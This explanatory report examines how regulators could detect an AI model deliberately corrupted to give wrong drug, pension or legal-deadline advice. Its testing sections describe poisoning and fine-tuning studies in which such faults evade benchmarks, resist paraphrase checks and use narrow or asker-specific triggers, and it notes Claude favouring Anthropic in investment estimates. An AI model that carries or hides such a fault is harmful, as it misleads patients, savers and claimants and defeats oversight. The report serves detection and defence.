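# How medical, financial and legal regulators could detect an AI model that gives deliberately wrong advice on narrow topics

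## The corrupted advice model and the three oversight regimes

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to answer questions from a large amount of text. Hospitals, banks and law firms build advice tools on these models, and millions of people ask general chatbots medical, financial and legal questions. Most of the wrong answers they get are accidental. A corrupted advice model is an AI model that someone has deliberately altered to give plausible but wrong advice on one narrow topic and normal advice on everything else. Researchers have built such models in experiments.

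Regulators have long dealt with bad advice by reviewing products before sale, collecting complaints, inspecting firms and, if those steps fail, opening investigations. They developed these methods for human advisers and conventional products. Whether the methods would detect a corrupted advice model depends first on whether any regulator has authority over the model, and then on how the fault appears from the outside.

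### How the fault differs from error, bias and drift

Every corrupted advice model has a trigger, meaning the topic, type of user or wording that brings out the wrong advice. Without the trigger, the model behaves like a good one.

An ordinary error, such as an invented fact (a hallucination), is a wrong answer that nobody intended. Ordinary errors are irregular. A model that makes up a court case today may make up a different one tomorrow, and nobody gains from either. Bias is more regular, since a biased model repeatedly treats some group of people worse. But bias usually grows out of the training data, tends to show across many topics, and is not designed to disappear during testing. Drift is a decline over time, as patients, markets or laws change and the model does not keep up. An inspector can find drift by comparing this year's results with last year's, but a corrupted model may have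 been wrong since its first day on sale, which leaves no earlier period of sound advice for comparison.

The deliberate fault appears rarely because its trigger is narrow, and the wrong answers all err in the same direction. They are plausible enough for a busy professional to accept. Somebody profits from them, much as an opioid maker stood to profit when it paid the US health-records company Practice Fusion to shape the on-screen prompts that doctors saw. Whoever altered the model has a reason to hide the change from tests, for example by choosing a trigger that the usual test questions don't cover.

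That person might work for the developer (the company that builds the model) or for the deployer (the hospital, bank, law firm or app that offers it to users). An outsider could also do it by slipping doctored text into the training data. This matters because a regulator may have power over only one of these parties.

Regulators cannot tell from a single answer whether a model is giving wrong advice deliberately. A corrupted model's false statement about a drug can match, word for word, a hallucination from an uncorrupted one. To distinguish the two, regulators need a pattern across many answers or evidence about how the model was made.

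### A running example, with a financial and a legal twin

This example uses assumed, round figures. A model used by doctors gives 1,000,000 answers a month. One answer in 10,000, or 100 a month, concerns the interaction between two particular drugs. In 70% of those, the model tells the doctor that a patient can safely take both at the usual doses, when the combination is dangerous. The model therefore gives 70 harmful answers a month, or 840 a year.

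The 70 deliberately wrong answers each month are 0.007% of everything the model writes. If the model also makes ordinary errors in 1% of its answers, those 70 are mixed in with roughly 10,000 accidental ones. The 30 correct answers about the same drug interaction make the pattern even harder to notice, because a doctor who doubts a wrong answer and asks again has a fair chance of getting the right one, and will probably put the first down to a glitch. The wrong answers let the maker of one of the drugs keep sales it would have lost if the model had given a proper warning.

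The financial twin steers pension savers towards a more expensive fund. If the fund charges half a percentage point more a year than an equivalent one, a pot of £100,000 that would have grown at 5% a year grows at 4.5% instead, and after 20 years it is about £24,000 smaller. The saver has no obvious reason to complain, because the balance has still more than doubled.

In the legal version, the model gives a filing deadline that is a month too late, but only for one type of claim. The harm is sudden and can be dated, because the court rejects the claim as late. This benefits the companies that usually defend against such claims, and the claimant may never learn that other people received the same wrong date.

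### Who oversees advice

Medical device law covers the product, financial regulation covers the firm and its conduct, and legal regulation covers the licensed lawyer or law firm.

| Sector | What the regulator oversees | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The product | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Notified bodies: certifiers that national authorities designate |
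| Finance | The firm and its conduct | Securities and Exchange Commission; FINRA for brokers; state regulators | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | National authorities applying common EU rules |
| Law | The licensed lawyer or firm | State courts and bars | Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), for solicitors in England and Wales | National and regional bars |

Doctors are licensed too, so a licensed person is responsible for any medical answer that passes through a doctor. The FDA regulates the software itself only if it meets the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), put the number of AI-enabled devices with marketing authorization at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most were authorized through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially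 equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Device makers also have duties after sale, including reporting adverse events, which are cases where the product caused or may have caused harm. These requirements don't apply to makers whose software falls outside the definition.

In finance, oversight depends on who is carrying on the business. A British firm that gives regulated advice answers to the FCA under the Consumer Duty, which requires good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable. Both apply whether a human or a program wrote the advice. So if a pension provider deploys the model in the financial twin, the provider answers for the result even if a supplier tampered with the model. Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the FCA, judged this framework sound in *AI and the future of retail financial services*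 (Mills, 2026), and no firm that responded argued for changing the accountability model. He adds that accountability becomes harder to trace as firms rely more on model providers, and a tampered model from a supplier would be a difficult example of this.

Legal regulators start with the licensed person or firm, and in England that can now be a firm whose software does most of the work. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) describes two such firms. Garfield.Law, which the SRA authorised in spring 2025, helps businesses pursue debts of up to £10,000. LawFairy, authorised in February 2026, analyses visa and citizenship eligibility. An SRA spokesperson said LawFairy went through the same authorisation as any other law firm. No other jurisdiction has followed so far, though Utah and Arizona are among the US states opening up to new kinds of legal provider.

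Both firms use fixed rules for much of the work, which limits what a corrupted language model could affect. At Garfield.Law, a lawyer also checks the documents that a language model drafts, and the client approves everything before it goes out. Its chief executive, Philip Young, told Thomas that lawyers now rarely need to change anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He may be right about ordinary errors, but rare corrections are not evidence against a deliberate fault on one type of claim, because a model with such a fault would also need few corrections until the trigger came up.

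### Decision-support software outside US device law

In the United States, software that warns doctors about drug interactions, as in the running example, may not be a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the device definition, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of that exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals; it displays or analyses medical information; it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional; and it lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

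The research-training provider CITI Program lists drug interaction alerts among the functions that typically meet the third condition, and the law firm Hooper Lundy gives drug interaction notices as an example of software that is not a device. Most of these are conventional alerts drawn from a database. It is debatable whether a doctor can really review the basis of a language model's free-text answer, and a developer could lose the exemption on that point. But the developer is the first to judge whether its product is exempt, and if it decides that it is, it does not have to ask the FDA.

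In January 2026 the FDA loosened its approach further. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it leaves undefined. This is sensible for software that works as intended, since adding bad options to a list doesn't help doctors, but it removes a small safeguard against a corrupted model, because seeing alternatives side by side can prompt a doctor to compare them. *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes a warning that language models may produce a wrong recommendation that the clinician fails to catch.

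The exemption is also poorly suited to this fault because it relies on the doctor's ability to look at the reasons instead of on official review. A corrupted model can give wrong reasons that support its wrong conclusions.

EU law has no matching exemption for software that advises professionals. The EU's 2017 device regulation generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment. The interaction checker that is exempt from FDA review would probably face outside review in Germany or France.

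### Has the FDA authorized any generative AI device?

In a paper of 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. That finding needs correcting, because on 25 June the company UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first software medical device with patient-facing large language models. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, connects the announcement to a clearance letter of 23 December 2025. If so, the finding was out of date before it was published. The consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, could not tell whether UpDoc meant the December clearance or a newer one.

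The generative part of the product seems to have a limited role. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the dosing algorithm, the maximum dose and the blood glucose targets, and the software computes instructions from those settings. A "Conversation Service" talks to the patient. Later changes to the product must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so that the same inputs always yield the same dose. The summary does not use the terms "large language model" or "generative AI", and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product under drug dose calculators.

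Innolitics concludes that the main risk in such a design is that the language model will collect the wrong facts or pass them on incorrectly. A corrupted model might misrecord a glucose reading for one kind of patient, and the dosing formula, which the model could not rewrite, would then compute a wrong dose from that reading.

Generative AI with a larger clinical role has reached American patients by another path, an FDA pilot called TEMPO. *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while they supply devices to patients under one Medicare payment model and gather data. The FDA expects to take up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. One participant is Limbic, whose voice agent delivers 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone to people with depression or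 anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* reports that clinicians review session content, receive safety alerts and can take over. The FDA has not authorized the service. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, from Innolitics, calls it the first generative AI device, as far as its author can tell, to do substantial clinical work in the US with the FDA's explicit knowledge under such a pilot.

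The Congressional Research Service's sentence is no longer strictly true, but the position behind it has changed little, because the one clearance on record covers a conversational layer around fixed dosing rules. The FDA has also granted "breakthrough" status to some generative products, including software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That status speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

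A settled policy is some way off. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, and its press release describes an approach to evaluation inspired by the way physicians train and qualify: first benchmarking, meaning scoring on fixed test questions, then confirmation in clinical use. On the page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* the agency stresses that the paper changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Hundreds of comments had come in by early November, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

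### General-purpose chatbots

The largest gap in oversight across the three sectors is the general-purpose chatbot, which belongs to none of them. HMP Global's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health* reports OpenAI's claim that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI opened a dedicated health service in January 2026. That month Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, explained why the agency would leave such products alone if they simply provide information. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said, according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. He added that one inaccurate result was no reason to shut a product down.

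This is defensible as a policy on ordinary error, since no source of health information is free of mistakes. It fits the running example poorly, because each of the 70 wrong answers, taken alone, is just one inaccurate result. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that the FDA already has the legal authority to act and should use it, and points to the mismatch between the name ChatGPT Health and marketing that disclaims diagnosis. Even if that argument is right, it doesn't protect patients until the agency acts on it.

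British finance has a similar gap in oversight. The FCA regulates activities, and Mills warns that general-purpose tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight. In the review's consumer research, around 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, with limited awareness that they will have no formal route to redress. Only 9% of consumers use traditional advice. If a chatbot steers a saver into the costlier fund, the saver may therefore have no regulated adviser to complain about, and the FCA does not receive a complaint that might have alerted it. The first of the review's seven priority recommendations is to secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities the FCA oversees and those it does not.

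In England and Wales, the law reserves only certain legal work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. Almost any person or chatbot may tell a claimant when a deadline falls. American states restrict legal practice by unlicensed people more broadly, but how those rules apply to software is unsettled. Redress is doubtful even in the regulated sector. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, questioned whether complaint systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement (Thomas).

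General consumer-protection law still covers the companies behind chatbots. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive practices, but it does not routinely check a model's answers about a particular pair of drugs.

Many firms build their advice products on general-purpose foundation models. Someone who corrupts one of these models can reach hospitals, pension providers and law firms at once, without the deployers knowing. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of a file on a foundation model that could support premarket review. Such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Companies that did not build the model, and may see little more of it than its answers, would therefore have to search for hidden faults themselves.

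## Why standard tests miss a narrow fault

Before releasing a new model, its developer usually tests it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. The FDA's discussion paper also puts benchmarks first. Medical benchmarks take many of their questions from licensing and entrance exams. A benchmark score is an average over many topics, and a model corrupted to give wrong advice on a narrow topic answers normally on almost all of them. Several research teams have found that the scores of such models change little.

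### Benchmark scores of corrupted models

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a large collection of text that developers have used to train language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words and word fragments), or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched uncorrupted models on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical AI.

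The tests were fairly thorough. Alber and colleagues used five sets of medical questions, totalling 6,493 items, and rearranged the answer choices so that a model could not gain from favouring a particular position. The benchmarks still missed a change that people could see when they read hundreds of passages the models had written. The team also tried three common remedies on corrupted models: an instruction to keep to evidence-based medicine, relevant research abstracts supplied with the question, and further training on sound medical answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. The models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the remedies might work better on a commercial chatbot.

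Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, worked with larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 1,200 hospital discharge notes to prepare sound and harmful advice on COVID-19 vaccination, prescribing and ordering diagnostic tests. They then used fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task, to train some copies of each model on the sound advice and others on the harmful advice. They compared the copies on 200 notes held back from training. In the prescribing task, the harmful advice was to combine ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, which raises the risk of serious bleeding.

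The results for GPT-4o are below. In each cell the figure for sound training comes first and the figure for harmful training second.

| Task | Change in advice | MedQA score | MedMCQA score | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Recommends the vaccine: 99.5% → 20.4% | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Prescribing | Recommends the dangerous combination: 0.5% → 60.2% | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
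| Test ordering | Recommends an MRI scan: 45.5% → 97.0% | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as being at the same level, which is slightly generous. The corrupted vaccination model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA and the corrupted prescribing model lost 6.5 on PubMedQA, more than sampling error readily explains. But an inspector would not see these gaps, because they appear only in comparison with a soundly trained version of the same model. The corrupted prescribing model's 61.2% on PubMedQA, for example, is nearly identical to the sound test-ordering model's 61.6%.

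The harmful training did leave a trace inside the models. In Llama 3.3, the numerical adjustments that fine-tuning adds to a model tended to be larger when more of the training examples were harmful. Yang and colleagues caution that without a clean model for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model's adjustments are unusually large. Technical audits that search for hidden behaviour have the same problem.

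General benchmarks also miss narrow faults. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) corrupted 12 open models to insert a chosen item, such as the name of a country, into one type of writing task. Benchmark scores changed by 1.0 percentage point on average, and the item appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks. The target tasks were poems and stories, so the results are evidence of how well a fault stays confined to its target task, but they provide little evidence about faulty advice.

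A drop in a general test score is weak evidence of tampering, and a regulator who investigated every drop would mostly find honest fine-tuning. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities and a second copy on true statements in the same format. On a benchmark of 14,042 questions, the misinformed copy scored 4.39 points below the original model. The truthful copy dropped almost as far, so the falsehoods accounted for only 0.31 points. When they repeated the experiment with a false claim about the spleen, the difference between the two copies was 0.21 points.

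In the running example, the fault would barely change the model's scores. Suppose the five medical question sets covered the two drugs as often as doctors ask about them, which is once in 10,000 questions. The sets would then contain an average of 0.65 questions on the drugs, with about an even chance of containing none. If they contained one and the model got it wrong, its overall score would fall by 0.015 of a percentage point. The standard error of GPT-4o's MedQA score was about 1.1 points, or some 14 questions, so a drop that small could not be distinguished from chance variation.

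Models trained on narrowly harmful material often start to misbehave on unrelated subjects too, so broad safety tests may catch an attacker who takes no care to confine the damage. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, general misbehaviour is more stable and efficient for a model to learn than the narrow form. Broad tests are less useful against an attacker who manages to keep the fault narrow. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an update on the same research, describes models that gave bad medical advice but did not respond in a misaligned way to general non-medical questions. Harmful training data can also pass an automated screen, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

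### When the test includes the right question

Adding questions about dangerous drug pairs to the benchmark would help, but a model that answers a direct question correctly may still give bad advice in a realistic case.

Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game. A program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only a model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was among four named cities. The program never changed, so any change in its choices had to come from the model. Eight models that had learned false capitals preferred the false answer on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often, so in this case the direct questions overstated the effect on decisions.

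A model can also pass a benchmark on a fact and still act on the false version, which is the greater worry for a regulator. In a version with less false training, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, and would have passed a benchmark on those facts. Yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the first model's choice switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 with the second model. Comparisons between two truthfully trained copies found only about three such switches for the first model and one or two for the second.

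They saw something similar in a model trained on real Facebook posts that inflated the number of arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In 15 of 36 answers, the model said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to questions that had not mentioned arson. When asked for a public briefing, the model made the claim in seven of nine answers.

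In the running example, testers should ask about the two drugs in more than one way. A model might correctly answer "Do these drugs interact?" but fail to flag the interaction when a doctor asks it to review a list of ten medicines that includes both. In the legal version of the example, testers could likewise include the deadline question in a request to plan a case. Such tests take longer to write and mark than multiple-choice questions, but they resemble the work that doctors and lawyers would give the model.

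### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also tested a way to check what a model writes without knowing in advance which topic is corrupted. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between pairs of terms, such as "drug A – may treat – disease B". Their graph had 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 links. The check runs in four steps:

1. A language model (they used GPT-4) reads the answer and rewrites each medical claim as a three-part statement of the kind the graph holds.
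2. A smaller model matches the terms to the nearest ones in the graph, so that "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma". Exact matches take priority.
3. The program looks for the statement in the graph. If it is there, the program accepts the claim. If not, it treats the claim as false.
4. For a negative claim, the program reverses the verdict. The graph has no link saying that aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke, so the claim that aspirin does not treat it comes out as true.

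The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 85.7%.

This is a good result for an automatic check, but the test set was very unlike a doctor's normal use of a model. The published figures and the overall accuracy of 78.1% imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check also flagged roughly 56% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, in a month of the running example, it would flag about 64 of the 70 corrupted answers and more than half a million sound ones.

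A high catch rate alone can be misleading. The team tried a second graph, which covered only about 11% of true, harmless relationships and had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. It caught 94.5% of harmful passages, more than the better graph did, because such a sparse graph rejects nearly everything.

A current language model would probably extract claims more accurately than GPT-4 did, which should reduce the false alarms. When the team skipped the extraction step and fed in statements taken or adapted from the graph, the F1 score rose to 99.3%. So the matching works well, and most of the errors come from turning free text into statements or from facts missing from the graph.

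Missing facts are the harder problem, particularly in the running example, where the corrupted answer denies an interaction. The program rejects the denial if the graph lists the interaction, but otherwise the fourth step counts the missing fact as a pass, and the program accepts "these drugs do not interact" as true. The check also misses a warning that the model leaves out, because there is no statement to reject, and a three-part statement has no natural place for a dose. A regulator that used this method for drug safety would want to add a complete and current interaction database to the graph.

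A wrong filing deadline should be easier to detect, since deadlines are written down in statutes and court rules, and a program can compare the date in an answer with a table. For the pension saver, a program could look up the charges on both funds, but the recommendation may contain no false statement. The model can quote the higher fee correctly and still steer the saver towards that fund by citing its "active oversight".

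### How many random answers reviewers would need to read

Suppose that a regulator, or a hospital's own safety team, draws answers at random and asks experts to review them. Let p be the chance that a random answer is corrupted and that the reviewer notices. It is the product of three numbers:

p = topic share × wrong rate × catch rate

In the running example, the two drugs come up in 1 answer in 10,000, and 70% of those answers are wrong. The wrong answers are designed to be plausible, so reviewers may miss some. If they catch 60% of the wrong answers they read, the chance that a reviewed answer reveals the fault is p = 0.0001 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.000042, or about 1 in 24,000.

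The chance that one answer turns up nothing is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers all turn up nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one catch, this must be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 71,000

At five minutes an answer, that is almost 6,000 hours of expert time, or more than three years for one full-time reviewer. A team that read 6,000 answers a month would take a year, during which the model would give 840 harmful answers. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, estimate that poisoning of health-care AI commonly goes undetected for 6 to 12 months. They base this on a synthesis of 41 studies and on hypothetical scenarios, not on measured cases.

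Vets use the same mathematics to look for rare diseases. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* gives an example from European surveillance of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. With 0.65 cases per 1,000 sheep, a country that tested 1,933 animals had about a 30% chance of finding no case, even if its tests were perfect. If the tests caught only half of the cases, the chance was 53%. The corrupted answers in the running example are about nine times rarer than the scrapie cases in this one.

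The "rule of three", which *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applies to samples from Thailand, is a quick way to judge a clean result. If n tests find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. So if perfect reviewers read 1,000 random answers and found no dangerous drug advice, the model could still be giving as many as 3,000 such answers in every million, far more than the 70 the corrupted model gives.

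The 60% catch rate is a guess, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* found that AI judges caught 77% to 85% of the chatbot behaviour that clinicians had rated as having "high potential for harm". At 85%, the sample in the running example would shrink to about 50,000 answers. But Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling their malicious answers from clean ones. If reviewers caught only 10%, they would need to read about 428,000 answers. The 60% figure could well be optimistic for a busy human reader, because judges know to look for suicide risk, whereas a reviewer who has no reason to doubt a calm statement about two drugs may not look it up.

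Sampling finds a narrow fault more easily in a specialized product because the topic comes up more often. If 1 in 50 answers from a pension app concerned the choice between the two funds, and the other rates stayed the same, about 355 random answers would be enough. But reviewers would probably miss more of the bad answers, because the costlier fund is a legitimate product. If they caught 5% of them, the sample would need about 4,300 answers.

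Even a sample of 71,000 answers would contain only about five corrupted ones, and reviewers would flag three of them. If 2% of all answers are ordinary errors (double the rate in the first version of the example), the sample would also contain more than 1,400 of those, and reviewers would flag about 860. Nothing would distinguish the three important flags from the rest.

The rate of harmful answers can exceed 2% on difficult medical questions. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a reviewer judged 8 of a model's 50 answers (16%) on radiation oncology to be harmful. The same reviewer also judged 13% of clinical experts' answers to be harmful, so some of these verdicts may reflect disagreement between specialists. A 16% rate would raise the number of unrelated flags from 860 to about 6,800.

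### What targeted questions gain

When a model's fault is narrow, nearly all randomly sampled questions fall on topics with nothing wrong. Reviewers can instead list the topics where bad advice would do the most harm or earn somebody the most money, and question the model about each. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes the equivalent in animal health, called "risk-based" sampling, where vets focus their tests on the animals most likely to be infected.

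When a question is about the affected pair of drugs, the topic share drops out of the formula. The chance of catching the fault from one answer is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and six answers give a 96% chance of catching it at least once. Testing a list of 500 topics this way takes 3,000 answers instead of 71,000, and one reviewer could read them in less than two months. Reviewers would also flag only about 36 ordinary errors, which is a manageable number.

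If the corrupted topic isn't on the list, 3,000 clean answers provide no reassurance about it. If there is an even chance that it is on the list, the chance of catching the fault is 48%. A list of 500 topics would also cover only a small part of medicine, since 1,000 drugs make 499,500 possible pairs. Six answers on each pair would come to about three million. A computer could generate them and check them against an interaction database, but there would be too many for people to read.

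Targeting also loses its advantage if the trigger depends on more than the topic. Suppose the model gives the wrong advice to only 1 in 20 of the people who ask about the two drugs, such as those who describe themselves in a certain way. The chance that one answer on the right topic reveals the fault falls from 42% to 2.1%, so reviewers need about 142 answers per topic instead of six. Covering 500 topics then takes about 71,000 answers, the same as random sampling, because a fault on 1 topic in 500, for 1 asker in 20, again affects 1 question in 10,000.

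Testers can recover some of the advantage by varying who appears to be asking. They could pose the same question as a hospital doctor, a nurse and a patient, mention different insurers, or change the country. But each added detail multiplies the number of combinations, and whoever corrupted the model only had to choose one. Rewording the questions is easier. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased the inputs to their fine-tuned GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell by about 43% on average, which suggests that inconsistent answers to different versions of a question can be a warning sign. When the attacker had prepared for paraphrasing, the drop was only about 10%, and with Llama 3.3 there was no drop.

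Anyone can download the standard benchmarks, so whoever corrupts a model can confirm that it still passes them. A regulator's own questions are more useful while they stay private, and they lose some of that value each time a developer sees them.

### Recognizing a deliberate pattern

The sample sizes above are all for finding a wrong answer, which is a separate task from recognizing a deliberate pattern. European guidance on animal disease, *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, makes a similar distinction. If every test is negative, officials can conclude with a stated confidence that the disease is rarer than some threshold, but one positive test does not allow them to conclude that it is more common than that threshold.

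The second task depends first on how reviewers record what they flag. If they write down only "error", the three corrupted answers look like the other 860 flagged answers. If they also note the topic and the direction of the error, they can see a cluster. The random sample of 71,000 would contain only about seven answers on the two drugs. On average, reviewers would flag three of those seven, compared with a little over 1% of answers elsewhere, and all three would understate the same danger. There is roughly a one in five chance that they would flag fewer than two.

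Reviewers who find a cluster of errors could ask the model another 50 questions about the two drugs and look up the correct answer each time, so that the catch rate no longer matters. A model with a 2% error rate would get about one wrong, while the corrupted model would get about 35 wrong. The questions should differ in wording and in the details of the patient, because 50 copies of one question provide less evidence than 50 different questions.

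The direction of errors is easiest to see in the legal example, where a wrong deadline is either too early or too late. If accidental errors were equally likely to be early or late, the chance of ten wrong dates all being too late would be 1 in 1,024. In the pension example, the equivalent pattern is a series of mistaken comparisons that always favour the same fund.

Reviewers can then change one detail at a time to see which one the error depends on. They might replace one of the drugs with a competitor's product that carries the same risk, swap the names of the two funds while keeping the charges the same, or ask for the filing deadline on behalf of the defendant instead of the claimant. If the model gives the missing warning once the favoured product is replaced, the error matches someone's interest rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

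This method can reveal bias that no single answer would show. A podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a test in which researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The summary treats this as a subtle training failure, which need not have been deliberate.

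A consistent, one-directional error that benefits somebody does not prove intent. A model that learned about a drug mainly from its maker's marketing might understate the risks every time. If a filing period was shortened last year, the deadlines given by a model with old training data will always be too late. Reviewers can test these explanations by checking whether other models make the same mistake and whether the wrong answer appears in old rules or product leaflets. A date that matches a repealed rule points to stale data. If the date matches no rule that ever applied, and models from other developers get it right, innocent explanations become less likely, and the reviewers need to find out who trained the model and on what data.

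## Checks by professionals, opponents and courts

A wrong answer that pre-release tests miss usually reaches a professional next. A doctor decides whether to follow a recommendation, a financial adviser judges whether a product suits the client, and a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for the law in it. All three regulatory regimes therefore depend on how often these professionals notice plausible but wrong advice.

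### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how physicians respond to deliberate errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional resources or both, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

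Physicians given sound recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included errors. A broader score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received one in only three of its six cases. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound recommendations, it put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the other three.

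*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each received 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), although they learned after each case whether the advice had been correct and lost points for a bad decision. They reported trusting the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, so some may have accepted advice they doubted. The 50% figure is rough because the participants came from a paid survey panel that did not verify their licences, and one of the two groups had only 45 seconds per case.

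Experience only partly protects professionals against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such studies, also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

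Doctors may take more care with a real patient than participants do in an experiment, where agreeing with a machine harms nobody. But between 30% and 52% of the suggestions in these three studies were wrong (excluding the mammography study's first ten), which ought to put people on guard. Doctors using a corrupted model would have much less warning. In the running example, about one answer in 14,000 is dangerous, so a doctor who asked the model 20 questions every working day would receive one roughly every three years. By then the doctor would have seen thousands of good answers, compared with the ten that opened the mammography study.

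The evidence that comes with an AI's answer also affects whether a doctor resists it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The AI's errors were its own, not planted for the study. Overall, seeing the AI's answers raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did.

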